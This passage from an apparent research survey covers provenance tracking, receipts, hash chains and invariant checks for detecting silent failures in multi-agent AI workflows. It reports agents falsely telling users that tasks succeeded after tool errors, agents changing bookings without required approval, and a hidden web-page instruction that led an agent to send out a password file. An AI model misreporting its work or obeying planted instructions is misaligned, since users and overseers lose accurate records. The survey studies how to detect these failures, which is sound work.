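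In the other experiment, the researchers changed the recommendation criteria to bar the expansion from adding to the first year's budget. All three systems included this condition in the memo. Execution lineage also updated the implementation plan to match, and scored 1.0 for consistency between documents, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary agents. It took 74 seconds, about twice as long as the others, because it redid the plan before the memo.

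Much of this follows from the set-up, because execution lineage had the dependency graph and a plan of what to redo, while the ordinary agents had to work out what was relevant. The results are good evidence that a correct graph can keep documents consistent. This matters because someone reading only the memo in the second experiment would have seen nothing wrong. Rosen and Rosen did not test graphs with missing dependencies, and three runs on one memo are too few to estimate how often ordinary agents make these mistakes.

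### Gaps between traces and lineage

Companies often have records from more than one system. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI set common names for the details of model calls, tool calls and agent runs. A span can include the model's name, the number of input and output tokens, and the tool's name. OpenLineage can record links between individual columns as well as whole datasets.

In the revenue workflow, an OpenTelemetry trace would show that agent C called a database tool, and an OpenLineage record could show that the dashboard read the revenue table. To connect the dashboard to C's call, someone has to add a shared identifier, such as the trace ID, to the lineage record. Even then, a link to the whole table does not show whether the dashboard used the row that C wrote. *ProvCards* (2026) describes the same difficulty in scientific workflows, whose components record provenance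 in incompatible formats and at different levels of detail.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a case where a trace breaks. An agent started a script that wrote a file and renamed it. A separate monitoring program then read the file and wrote to its own log. Langfuse, a platform for tracing AI applications, recorded the agent's activity but not what the monitoring program did with the file.

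Agent-Warden works in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It marks every file that the agent's processes write, and every process that reads a marked file. It reconstructed the chain in all 120 runs, but Cui and colleagues had designed the chain around these rules, so the perfect score doesn't measure how many broken traces it would repair in a real company. Agent-Warden doesn't record prompts, and it doesn't yet follow data through network connections, so it would lose the revenue figure if C sent it to a database on another computer. It also links a finished process to its parent even if the parent never used the result, which contributes to dependency explosion.

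*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines kernel events with the text of model calls, which it reads unencrypted on the agent's computer. It links a response to an action by checking which process started which, how soon the action followed, and whether both contain the same file name or command. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page made an agent send a password file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and a second language model identified the attack from those 37.

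*K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a paper on an AI research assistant, describes a simpler approach. The assistant's software compares the working folder before and after each command, so it detects which files the command changed but not which ones it read.

### Checking actions before they run

Most of these developers tested whether their system could reconstruct a chain of events they already knew about. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) measured how many faulty actions a provenance check would stop. Their system, ProvenanceGuard, uses a language model to examine a tool call before the harness runs it. It checks whether the tool suits the user's request, whether the parameters come from the request or earlier results, and whether the request could reasonably mean something else. If a user wants to request $30 from Daniel and the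 agent tries to send Daniel $30, the check should stop the payment.

ProvenanceGuard was tested with 11 models on two sets of labelled cases. In the set taken from Agent-SafetyBench, which consists mostly of unclear requests, it missed 2.1% of the faulty actions on average, while a model that only judged whether each action was right missed 44.3%. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks, the rates were 18.7% and 32.4%, respectively.

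ProvenanceGuard also raises false alarms. It interrupted 13% of the WorkBench tasks that the agent completed successfully, compared with 31.2% for the simple judge. If one action in 100 were faulty and the WorkBench rates applied, then out of 1,000 actions ProvenanceGuard would stop about eight of the ten faulty ones and interrupt about 129 of the 990 good ones. Somebody would have to review about 137 actions to find the eight errors. Some of the 129 interruptions of good actions might still be useful, because an agent can succeed by guessing what an unclear request meant.

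ProvenanceGuard would probably let the revenue error through. When agent C tries to write $44 million to the database, the tool is suitable, the request is clear and the figure comes from B's result.

### Measured overhead

Data engineers measured the overhead of provenance tracking long before they applied it to agents. Interlandi and colleagues (2015) built Titian to trace individual records through Spark, a widely used data-processing engine, and reported that it rarely added more than 30% to the running time. Pasquier and colleagues (2017) described CamFlow, which records activity across a whole Linux system from inside the kernel. *ProvQML* (2026) measured the overhead of recording which rows influenced a machine-learning model. The largest calculation took 273 seconds with provenance, compared with 54 seconds on a comparable system without it.

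*The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured what eight agent frameworks leave on disk after answering questions about 600 KB of documents.

| Cost | System | Measured by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Flowcept | Rosendo and colleagues | Under 1% more running time |
| Recording | AgentSight | Zheng and colleagues | 0.4% to 4.9% more running time |
| Recording | Agent-Warden | Cui and colleagues | 0.2% to 3.5% more running time |
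| Recording | Titian | Interlandi and colleagues | Rarely over 30% more running time |
| Recording | ProvQML | *ProvQML* | Up to 5 times the running time |
| Storage | Eight agent frameworks | Yu and colleagues | 0 to 5.1 MB per task |
| Querying | Flowcept | Rosendo and colleagues | 3 to 10 seconds per question |
| Model-based analysis | LMLineage, with a graphics processor | Hou and colleagues | About 1 second per turn in replayed sessions, 12 seconds per case in a separate test |
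| Model-based analysis | LMLineage, without one | Hou and colleagues | 0.11 to 168 seconds per job |
| Model-based analysis | ProvenanceGuard | She and colleagues | 3.6 model calls, 2.9 to 7.5 seconds and $0.011 per case |

The overhead percentages depend on what else the computer is doing. An agent spends much of its time waiting for a model to respond, so a little extra work by the harness adds little to the total running time. ProvQML tracks individual rows through a heavy calculation, so recording is a large part of the work. Agent-Warden's figures come from a stress test that repeated file and process operations 1,000 times, so its overhead on an ordinary agent is probably smaller.

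Some of the differences are also too small to measure reliably. AgentSight's 4.9% is about one second on a 23-second coding task, with three runs for each condition, and a model's response time could easily vary by that much. Agent-Warden's lowest result was 0.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. It seems safe to say that recording slows an agent by a few per cent at most in these tests, but not that one system is faster than another.

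Model-based checks take longer because they add model calls. If every tool call needed a check as long as ProvenanceGuard's, a workflow with 20 calls would take 1 to 2.5 minutes longer. LMLineage runs in parallel, so the agent doesn't wait, but a reader may see a wrong sentence before the check finishes.

Storage grows fastest in frameworks that save the whole conversation after every step. If each round adds the same amount of text, 200 rounds leave 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 rounds' worth of text on disk instead of 200. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, an agent read the same 2 KB file 200 times and left 323 MB on disk. In a company's system for preparing supply-chain quotes, the median task left 715 KB, but one left 131 MB, of which only 2.6 MB was the finished work.

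Most of the recorded data is repetition. When Yu and colleagues stored each distinct piece of content only once, the records shrank by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7, and they could reconstruct the conversations just as well. A larger record isn't necessarily more complete. CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK each recorded about 0.3 MB per task, but only the OpenAI records were enough to reconstruct exactly what the model had received at each step.

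### Privacy and retention of prompts

Stored prompts may contain customer data, private emails or unpublished accounts. Wang and colleagues warn that more detailed provenance increases the risk of exposing this information. PROV-AGENT's wrapper records prompts and responses in full, and AgentSight can collect prompts that an application's developer chose not to log. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out prompts and responses by default.

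Companies may also have a legal duty to delete personal data, and Yu and colleagues point out that larger records make this more work. Storing each piece of content once leaves fewer copies to find, but the company must first check whether other runs still use the shared copy. K-Dense BYOK only adds lines to its log, which helps preserve the history but makes it harder to remove a name. One solution is to keep personal data in a separate file and put only a reference to it in the log.

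Early deletion limits how far back an investigator can trace an error. Suppose a company deletes prompts after 30 days and a customer reports a wrong figure after 45. The graph may still link the figure to agent A and the PDF, but nobody can see the text the harness gave A. A stored hash can confirm that a surviving copy of the PDF is the one A used, but it cannot restore the prompt. LMLineage saves space by storing positions in the original documents instead of the text, so its records are useless once the company deletes the originals. To choose a sensible retention period, the company needs to know how long its failures usually go unnoticed.

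## Controlled experiments on how errors spread unnoticed

Researchers can study silent failures by planting an error in a workflow, or by setting tasks whose correct result they already know. They can then look for signs of the failure in the agents' traces, costs and reports.

### Runs with and without a planted error

Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, used fault injection on a team of agents. They selected 32 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions for AI assistants. Each task comes with a file, such as a spreadsheet, a PDF or a recording. A coordinator model selects the next specialist agent, and the agents exchange results through a shared memory.

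The researchers ran each task once on clean data and once on corrupted data, keeping the agents, prompts, tools and random seeds the same. This gave 614 pairs of runs across GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B. They mostly corrupted the data after a tool had extracted it, because extraction errors are more common than damaged files.

| Type of file | Planted errors |
|---|---|
| Tables | Swapped columns, wrong labels, symbols in number cells, duplicate rows, irrelevant columns, changed units |
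| Documents | Scanning errors, changed numbers, blacked-out text, shuffled paragraphs, encoding errors, missing sections |
| Images | Blur, noise, low resolution, a covered area, low contrast, a watermark |
| Audio | Background noise, changed speed, muffled sound |

To compare two runs, Mazhar and colleagues reduced each event in a trace to a short signature, such as which agent the coordinator chose, or which tool ran and whether it succeeded. The signatures leave out the text and numbers that the agents exchanged. The edit distance ED is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list of signatures into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer list gives a score between 0 (identical) and 1 (completely different):

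d = ED(S, S′) / max(|S|, |S′|).

Suppose a clean run of the revenue task has five events. The coordinator chooses a document agent, the PDF reader succeeds, the coordinator chooses a calculation agent, the calculation succeeds, and the coordinator chooses a writing agent. In a second run, garbled text leads the coordinator to call a fact-checking agent, which opens the PDF again. That adds two events, so the distance is 2/7, or about 0.29. In a third run, the extracted table has its two columns swapped. The agents go through the same five events as in the clean run, so the distance is 0, even though the €40 million they report is wrong.

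Runs sometimes differ even without a planted error. When the researchers repeated clean runs of 20 tasks five times each, the median distance between runs was 0 and the mean was 0.05.

The corrupted runs fell into four groups:

| | Same outcome as the clean run | Different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Near-identical trace | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Different trace | 40.3% | 39.9% |

These shares appear to combine all three models. The table lists 40.3% of runs as taking a detour and still reaching the clean run's outcome, which falls between the separate figures of 48.6% for GPT-5-mini, 38.3% for Qwen and 35.4% for Llama. Mazhar and colleagues call this recovery, but it includes runs that repeat a wrong answer from the clean run.

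The 15.3% are entirely silent failures. In one of them, the researchers put a watermark on an image and asked for a list of the fractions in it. The agents took exactly the same steps as they had without the watermark, but the list was missing some entries. In a recovered run, by contrast, symbols in the number cells of a spreadsheet increased the work from three steps to nine, but the agents still reached the original answer.

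By these figures, an alarm that went off whenever the shape of a run's trace differed from that of the clean run would catch 72% of runs with a changed outcome (39.9 of 55.2 percentage points). Half of its alarms would be for runs that had recovered. Even this estimate is optimistic, because a company has no clean run of the same task and would have to compare each run with earlier runs on other data, whose traces differ for ordinary reasons.

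Token use was an even weaker signal. The silent failures used a median of 1.0 times as many tokens as the clean run, and the recovered runs used 1.5 times as many. When both the trace and the outcome changed, runs that stopped early used 0.71 times as many and those that continued longer used 2.1 times as many. About 84% of runs that used more than twice as many tokens as the clean run gave a wrong answer, compared with 76% of those that used less than 1.2 times as many. A token limit would therefore cut off some of the retries that fix an error and miss silent failures with normal token use.

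The harness also kept a dependency log of the earlier items that each tool result, message and memory entry came from. This lineage remains useful when the trace looks normal. In the watermark run, following it forward from the altered image would show which later results to check or withdraw.

Mazhar and colleagues could trace the error forward because they had planted it and knew where it started. An investigator without that knowledge would have to work backwards from a suspicious result and rank its possible sources, which the researchers leave for future work. They also do not report how many items the log flagged or how many of those were wrong.

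### Damage from repeated editing

Models also introduce their own errors, which can build up when an agent edits the same document many times. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

The benchmark pairs every editing task with a second task that reverses it, and has no answer key. In one example, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a fresh session, the model then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If it does both tasks perfectly, the result matches the original. Ten of these round trips make up a workflow of 20 interactions.

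The starting documents are real and a few thousand tokens long, and the model also receives related files that it doesn't need. For each domain, the researchers wrote a program that extracts a document's content and scores how much of it has survived. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't affect it.

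In April 2026, the best three of the 19 models lost about 25% of the content on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished with 80.9%, Claude 4.6 Opus with 73.1% and GPT 5.4 with 71.5%. The average loss across all 19 was 50%. Newer models may well do better, so the exact losses are probably out of date.

Results varied widely between domains. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved essentially everything, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the researchers' threshold of 98% in only 11 of the 52 domains.

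A short test would have made the models look much safer, so a company that tries an agent on one or two edits would learn little about what happens after 20. GPT 5.4 preserved 94.3% of the content after the first round trip. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost equal at that point, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but finished at 48.3% and 64.1%.

The damage is also uneven. If GPT 5.4 had lost the same share of the content on every round trip, it would have finished with 56% of it, not 71.5%. Possibly, some documents are badly damaged while others stay almost intact. eDiscovery Today's *DELEGATE-52 Shows That LLMs Corrupt Your Documents Over Time* (2026) reports that massive errors caused 80% of the total damage. Someone who spot-checks a few passages could easily miss such a rare error.

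When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools to read and write files and run code, the models' final scores were an average of 6 points lower than without the tools. GPT 5.4 dropped from 71.5% to 68.3%. The harness was basic, and a better one might change the result.

Asking a model to compare two versions of a document isn't a reliable check either. The researchers tried several general-purpose similarity measures, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, and none explained more than a quarter of the variation in the scores from their specialised programs.

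A provenance graph of these workflows would be a simple chain of versions, and its shape would not reveal the loss. But if the harness kept every version, an investigator could compare them to find the step where an entry disappeared. The harness could also check an invariant at each step. For example, when an agent splits a ledger, the new files must together contain every transaction in the old one, and a short program can test this without reversing the edit.

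Round trips can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a model converts the ledger to euros at the wrong exchange rate, then converts it back at the same rate. The final ledger matches the original, but anyone who used the euro version had the wrong figures. On the other hand, the benchmark excludes easy jobs that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet. Everyday losses could therefore be higher or lower than 25%.

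### Wrong records behind a finished task

In business software, an agent's work often ends with a change to a database and a message to a customer, but the message may not match the database. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the reservation and says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty.

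ThinkingBox tests agents on 507 tasks at five fictional organisations: a shop, a travel company, a car insurer, a bank's IT desk and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. A language model plays the customer or employee and reveals details only when the agent asks for them. Every run starts with a fresh copy of the records. When a run ends, the software compares a hash of the final database with the hash of the expected one.

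This hash can test whether the result is right, because somebody worked out the correct records in advance. The agent may reach those records by any route. In 30 of the tasks, the test also checks the agent's final message, for example whether it warned the traveller that the hotel could not guarantee a quiet room.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task. They then examined the 79,853 failures among 121,680 runs by 12 of the models to see how many would have looked like successes to someone who saw only the conversation and the tool calls. In 67% of the failures, the agent signalled that it was done without asking a question, made at least one call to a tool that changes records, and received no explicit error from its last tool call.

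A total of 53,697 failed runs looked finished. Even if all 41,827 successful runs did too, more than half of the runs that looked finished had failed. The proportion would be lower for the best models, because these 12 models together passed only 34% of their runs.

Failures often left more than one kind of error in the final database. In 78% of them, a field had the wrong value; in 43%, the agent had made a change it should not have made; and in 25%, a required change was missing.

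#### Errors missing from the agent's report

In one run, an employee at the bank asked for write access to an administration program. The agent tried to grant it, and the tool returned an error because the employee already had read-only access. The agent then told the employee that it had updated the access. It should have removed the read-only access, then granted write access and opened a support ticket.

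The harness recorded this error, and only the agent's report left it out. A program that compared the report with a receipt for the tool call would have caught the false statement. Li and colleagues put 80% of failures, on average across models, in the same broad category, in which the agent met a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup and did not recover. They checked for this category first, so it also includes runs that had other faults.

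Raising an alarm for every tool error would be impractical because agents averaged between one and three errors per run, depending on the model, and often recovered. The harness would have to check whether a later call did what the failed call was meant to do.

The 67% figure shows how unreliable the usual signs of completion are. It does not measure how often agents misreport their work, because an agent that honestly said it could not complete the task and then ended the conversation would also count as having finished.

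An accurate report can also describe a wrong action. A customer of the insurer asked for more time to pay. The agent saw that she had already received two extensions in 12 months, the limit for her type of customer, and granted a third. It then told her that her account showed three. Every tool call succeeded and the message was true, so only someone who knew the limit would notice the problem.

In another case, a shop customer asked about the status of a complaint over a missing parcel. The agent answered correctly, and the customer said this solved the problem. Company policy required the agent to put the complaint on hold while the carrier investigated. The agent never did so, and nobody in the conversation had any reason to notice.

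#### Repeating a task to find errors

One possible check is to run the same task twice and compare the results. How well this works depends on whether a model fails at random or always on the same tasks. The last column in the table below is calculated from the others.

| Model | Runs passed | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks never passed | Share of failed runs that were on tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
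| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 | 70% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 | 14% |

Kimi-K3 solves most tasks at least some of the time, so a second run will often disagree with a wrong first one. GPT-6 Astra is much more consistent, which is useful when it is right, but 70% of its failed runs were on tasks for which it never produced the correct records. Two wrong runs may still differ from each other, which would be a reason to suspect an error.

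Microsoft later tested Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 67.2% of its runs and passed 241 tasks on all 20 attempts, according to the company's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*. Its predecessor's results were almost the same.

Microsoft also used the database check to train a model. In one task, a traveller wants to exchange a suite for a cheaper room, and company policy requires a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B changed the booking without approval in 15 of 20 runs. After training on other tasks with the check as the reward, it left the booking unchanged in all 20. The number of tasks it passed every time rose from 38 to 107. Microsoft points out that such training does not discourage errors that the checks miss.

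Some of the recorded failures may have been caused by the simulated customer. In an audit of 19,390 customer messages, two language models flagged 6.3% as containing something the customer's instructions did not support. Human reviewers agreed with the models less often on flagged messages than on messages the models judged fine, so the real share may be lower.

### Security flaws that pass through several agents

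Some workflows include an agent that reviews the other agents' work. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, studied how security flaws get past such reviewers. They gave 150 Python programming tasks to seven agent systems, four of which divide the work among several agents, and collected 1,030 usable traces. All seven systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is small and now old.

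Each piece of code went through four checks. The first two tested whether it was valid Python and whether it passed the available functional tests. The third scanned it for known security problems, and the fourth scored how easily an attacker could exploit it. In total, 252 pieces passed the first two checks but failed at least one of the others. The researchers read these by hand and confirmed 170 silent failures, so about a third had been wrongly flagged.

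In one confirmed case, an agent had to fix a program that ran commands built from user input. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The functional tests passed because they used only harmless input.

In 82 of the 170 cases, the agents left out a necessary protection. In 36, they added a protection that an attacker could get around, and in the other 52, they introduced a new flaw while doing the task.

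Bai and colleagues used the traces to find where each flaw first appeared. The systems with several agents produced 115 of the failures, and in 87 of these the flaw was already in the plan or design. In one example, a planning agent described how to read a file that the user names but did not mention that the program must stay inside a safe folder. The programming agent followed the plan, and the reviewing agent approved the program after checking that it did everything in the plan.

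A backward trace would lead an investigator from the faulty code to this plan. But the plan contains no false statement, so the investigator would notice the gap only by comparing the plan with a list of security requirements. An automatic check could make the same comparison before any agent writes code.

The reviewing agents rarely flagged the flaws in these 170 cases, but the researchers selected only cases in which a flaw had reached the final code. The sample excludes cases in which a reviewer found the flaw and another agent fixed it, so it doesn't establish how often reviewers catch flaws in general.

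Different systems often made the same mistake. On 26 of the tasks, at least three systems left the same type of weakness, and these cases account for 107 of the 170 failures. The shared model is one likely reason, although Bai and colleagues could not separate its influence from that of the tasks and prompts. When a company uses a second agent system to check the first, the two systems' errors may therefore not be independent.

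### Natural frequency

None of these percentages estimates how often silent failures happen in real companies, because Mazhar and colleagues deliberately introduced the error in every corrupted run. Suppose a company runs 10,000 workflows a month and the 15.3% applies to it. If 1% of the workflows receive a corrupted input, about 15 will fail silently with a normal-looking trace, compared with about 153 if 10% do. The experiment provides no evidence about which rate is more realistic.

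The 15.3% average depends on the mix of planted errors. That mix includes watermarks and muffled recordings, so the average is of little use to a company whose agents mostly read spreadsheets. Mazhar and colleagues also warn that a different arrangement of agents could change the rates.

Bai and colleagues chose many of their tasks to find more examples of particular patterns, so the 170 security failures they found in 1,030 traces (16.5%) don't give a general failure rate. They also read only the code that their automatic tests had flagged, so they may have missed other flaws in the traces.

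ThinkingBox comes closer to ordinary office work, but its designers wrote the tasks and records themselves. They removed tasks with broken tools or unclear goals, both of which agents encounter in real companies. Its failure rates are useful for comparing models and checks under the same conditions.

The experiments also provide very little evidence about detection latency, because the researchers could check each result as soon as the run ended. ThinkingBox finds the empty field in the quiet-room booking immediately, whereas a real traveller would find out at check-in, perhaps weeks later.

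## Controlled experiments on receipts and integrity checks

A company has no answer key like ThinkingBox's for its own workflows, but it can compare what an agent writes with the harness's record of the agent's tool calls, and the tools' results with invariants. Researchers have tested both kinds of comparison by planting errors.

### Comparing an agent's statements with receipts

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a harness that writes a receipt for every tool call. Suppose agent D searches the finance department's mailbox for corrections to the accounts before it drafts the board memo, and the search returns three emails. The receipt would contain these fields:

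| Field | Content for agent D's search | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique code | Lets D cite this call in its answer |
| Tool | Email search | Shows which tool ran |
| Input hash | Hash of the search terms | Reveals a later change to the terms |
| Output hash | Hash of the three emails | Reveals a later change to the stored results |
| Count | 3 | Tests statements about how many results there were |
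| Facts | Senders and subject lines | Tests statements about names and other details |
| Time | Time of the call and its duration | Places the call in the run |
| Signature | Code calculated with a secret key | Shows that the harness wrote the receipt |

The signature is an HMAC, a short code that the harness calculates from other fields and a secret key. The model has no access to the key, so it can write text that looks like a receipt but cannot produce a valid signature. The formula printed in the paper leaves out the count and the facts, although according to the text, changing the count would invalidate the signature. Unless a developer adds both fields to the formula, somebody with access to the stored receipts could change the 3 to a 5 without invalidating the signature.

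After the search, the harness gives D the emails and the receipt's identifier. A program then compares D's answer with the receipts:

- If D writes that it also checked the ledger, the program finds no receipt for a ledger query. D invented the call.
- If D writes that it found five corrections, the number doesn't match the count of 3.
- If D writes that it found no corrections, the count shows that it left out three results.

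D might also fail to mention the search, leaving a receipt that no statement refers to. The program can list such receipts, but agents often run searches that turn out not to matter, so an unused receipt is weak evidence of a failure. Basu describes this case but does not test it.

The test used 1,800 simulated agent responses in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained a planted error, with 200 examples of each error type.

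| Planted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Invented tool call | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact from a tool's output | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as a tool's output | 82.3% |
| Citation of a source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms on 4% of correct responses and about 12 milliseconds of added time. But the six rates in the table average only 87%, and each type has the same number of examples, so the 91% looks slightly too high. A comparison method, which asked the model the same question twice and flagged any differences, detected 45% of the errors, raised false alarms on 12% of correct responses, and took three to five seconds.

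Looking up a receipt is simple, so most of the misses probably arise earlier, when the program tries to recognise a claim in ordinary prose. In Mandarin, for example, it sometimes misread counts because Chinese groups large numbers in ten thousands. To make claims easier to find, the harness asks the model to label each one with its type of source and a receipt identifier. Models did this 85% to 92% of the time. A model can also mislabel its own inference as a tool's output, and the program then falls back on comparing the text with the receipt, which is less reliable.

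Training can improve a model's provenance labels. In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the tool call and passage behind every sentence, and to state whether the sentence quotes the passage, condenses it or draws an inference from it. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer earned no reward if any of these labels failed a check. The model's traceability score rose from 77.5% to 93.6% during this stage.

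### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A signature protects a single receipt, but it doesn't show whether somebody has deleted another one. If an administrator removes the receipt for a mistaken payment, all the remaining signatures are still valid.

A hash chain makes the deletion visible by including the previous record's hash in each new one:

Hᵢ = h(rᵢ, Hᵢ₋₁),

where rᵢ is the new receipt and h is the hash function. Suppose the log contains one receipt from each of agents A, B, C and D. If somebody deletes B's receipt, the hash stored with C's no longer matches what comes before it. Somebody who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later hashes, or simply cut off the end, so the company needs to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else.

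To check one old receipt against the latest hash, a reader needs every record that came after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. If a, b, c and d are the hashes of the four receipts, the tree's root is

h(h(a, b), h(c, d)).

To prove that C's receipt is in the log, the harness supplies d and h(a, b). The reader calculates c from the receipt, combines it with d, combines the result with h(a, b), and compares the outcome with a saved copy of the root. Doubling the number of receipts adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million receipts needs about 20 hashes.

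*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) builds a log of this kind for the memory that agents keep between sessions. Whoever writes an entry signs it, and the log stores a hash of the entry's identifier and signature. When someone deletes an entry, the software adds a deletion notice to the log and keeps the original hash.

A full verification took a median of 82 microseconds, and writing an entry took 214. Checking the signature took up almost all of the verification time, at 81 microseconds when measured separately. A Merkle check took another 3.2, which would bring the total above 82, so the figure for full verification may not include one. These times are tiny compared with a model call, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

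Producing a Merkle proof was slower, taking 16 microseconds for a log of 16 entries and 299 for a log of 256. The proof only doubles in length, from four hashes to eight, so the 18-fold increase in time suggests that the software recalculates much of the tree for each proof. If the time keeps growing in proportion to the log, a proof for a million entries would take more than a second. A better implementation could store the intermediate hashes.

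### Receipts attached to the wrong statement

A genuine receipt can still mislead if it belongs to a different statement. Suppose the board memo cites a real passage from a draft of the accounts, and the log correctly shows that agent D opened the accounts. Both records pass their checks, even if D opened the final version and never saw the draft.

*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single hash to cover the claim, its position in the answer, the cited passage, the steps that led to the answer, and the version of the source. Replacing any of these with a part from another run changes the hash.

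Of 1,280 such swaps, 1,275 were detected, while about 0.3% of genuine receipts were wrongly rejected. When a claim was moved from one answer to another, a system with citations and a separate log detected only 18% of the swaps. Giving the citation and the log a shared run number raised this to 23%, and the combined hash raised it to 99%. Each check took 0.47 milliseconds.

The combined hash shows which passage a claim cites, but not whether the passage supports the claim. In another test, Hu and colleagues altered each of 16 valid receipts in nine ways, such as changing a quotation or the order of the steps, and the software rejected all 144 altered versions. They also wrote 16 misleading claims that shared many words with their sources. All 16 passed the software's simple test for support, which requires at least half of a claim's words to appear in the source. Agent A's claim that this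 year's revenue was €40 million would probably pass too, because the accounts contain nearly all of its words.

A stricter test that also looks for conflicting numbers and names did better. On 384 pairs of claims and passages that people had labelled, it accepted 7% of the unsupported claims, compared with 32% for the simple test. On types of error not used to calibrate it, it accepted 9% of the unsupported claims and rejected 16% of the supported ones.

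### Valid receipts for wrong results

The receipt for agent D's mailbox search would be just as valid if the mail server had returned only three of five emails. Basu explicitly excludes wrong tool data from the problems receipts can detect. Of the responses that passed every receipt check, 1.3% were wrong, mostly because the tool's data was wrong. The tools in that test were simulated, so the 1.3% is not an estimate of how often real tools return bad data.

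The same paper makes a similar point about zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove cryptographically that a particular model produced a particular answer. These proofs can take minutes per query, and a model that runs exactly as designed can still produce a false statement.

A software fault can also make the harness log and sign the wrong output. Hu and colleagues state that their guarantees depend on a trustworthy recorder. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes receipts that the receiver of an action attests. For instance, the company database would confirm that it had received agent C's row. This would help establish that C wrote the row but, as the end-to-end argument implies, not that the $44 million figure in it is correct.

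### The count identity

Sometimes a harness can test a tool's result without knowing the right answer. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi do this for APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data from each other. Their system, SilentGuard, mainly targets APIs that ignore part of a request but still return a plausible result.

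They first tested whether this happens in real services by sending 15 public research APIs a correct query and several versions with a plausible mistake in a filter name. Ten of the 15 ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned a success code with the count for all records. The largest error was in ChEMBL, a database of molecules, which returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. Some APIs also ignored a filter if its value contained a typo, or returned fewer records per page than requested without reporting an error. Eleven of the 15 failed silently in at least one of these ways. The researchers provoked these failures, so the result shows that they are easy to trigger but not how often they occur in normal use.

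SilentGuard detects an ignored filter by running further queries. Suppose a catalogue contains 400 tissue samples, of which 120 are tumours and 280 are not. An agent queries the number of tumours, and the harness then queries the number of non-tumours and the total. The two counts must add up to the total.

| Behaviour of the API | Tumours | Not tumours | All samples | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
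| Works correctly | 120 | 280 | 400 | Passes |
| Ignores the filter | 400 | 400 | 400 | Fails, because the sum is 800 |
| Adds one to every count | 121 | 281 | 401 | Fails, because the sum is 402 |
| Ignores the word "not" | 120 | 120 | 400 | Fails, because the sum is 240 |
| Counts 30 "tumour-adjacent" samples as tumours | 150 | 250 | 400 | Passes |

The last two rows show the limits of the check. In the first, the API ignores "not" but still gives the agent the correct count of 120. The check fails because the API mishandles the harness's own query. A failed check therefore proves that the API mishandled at least one query, but the agent's number may still be correct. In the final row, the API makes the same mistake consistently, so the wrong count of 150 passes.

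For a request with several conditions, the harness tests each condition C in turn:

N(F) + N(F without C, and not C) = N(F without C),

where F is the full request and N is the number of matching records. This takes two extra queries per condition. If 150 samples passed quality control and 45 of those are tumours, the other 105 must be the ones that passed quality control and are not tumours.

The identity also assumes that every record either meets a condition or doesn't. If 20 of the 280 other samples have no recorded type, a database may leave them out of both groups. The sum is then 120 + 260 = 380, and the check fails even though the API works as designed. A third query for blank values would fix this, but SilentGuard does not make one.

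### Evidence, permission and enforcement

Dip and colleagues tested SilentGuard on seven open models with 36 tasks. In each task, an agent had to find how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The researchers planted six types of fault in the catalogue's API, such as an ignored filter or a count that never went above five. The API returned only the count, so the agent couldn't inspect the records, and repeating a query gave the same wrong number.

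The table compares several ways of handling the results. The judge is a second model that decides whether to trust each response.

| Treatment of tool results | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Judge without the extra queries, harness blocks | 70.8% | 83.7% |
| Judge with the extra queries, harness warns | 71.2% | 86.5% |
| Judge with the extra queries, harness blocks | 6.1% | 81.7% |
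| Count check, harness warns | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Count check, harness warns and agent may abstain | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard, harness withholds the count | 1.7% | 84.9% |

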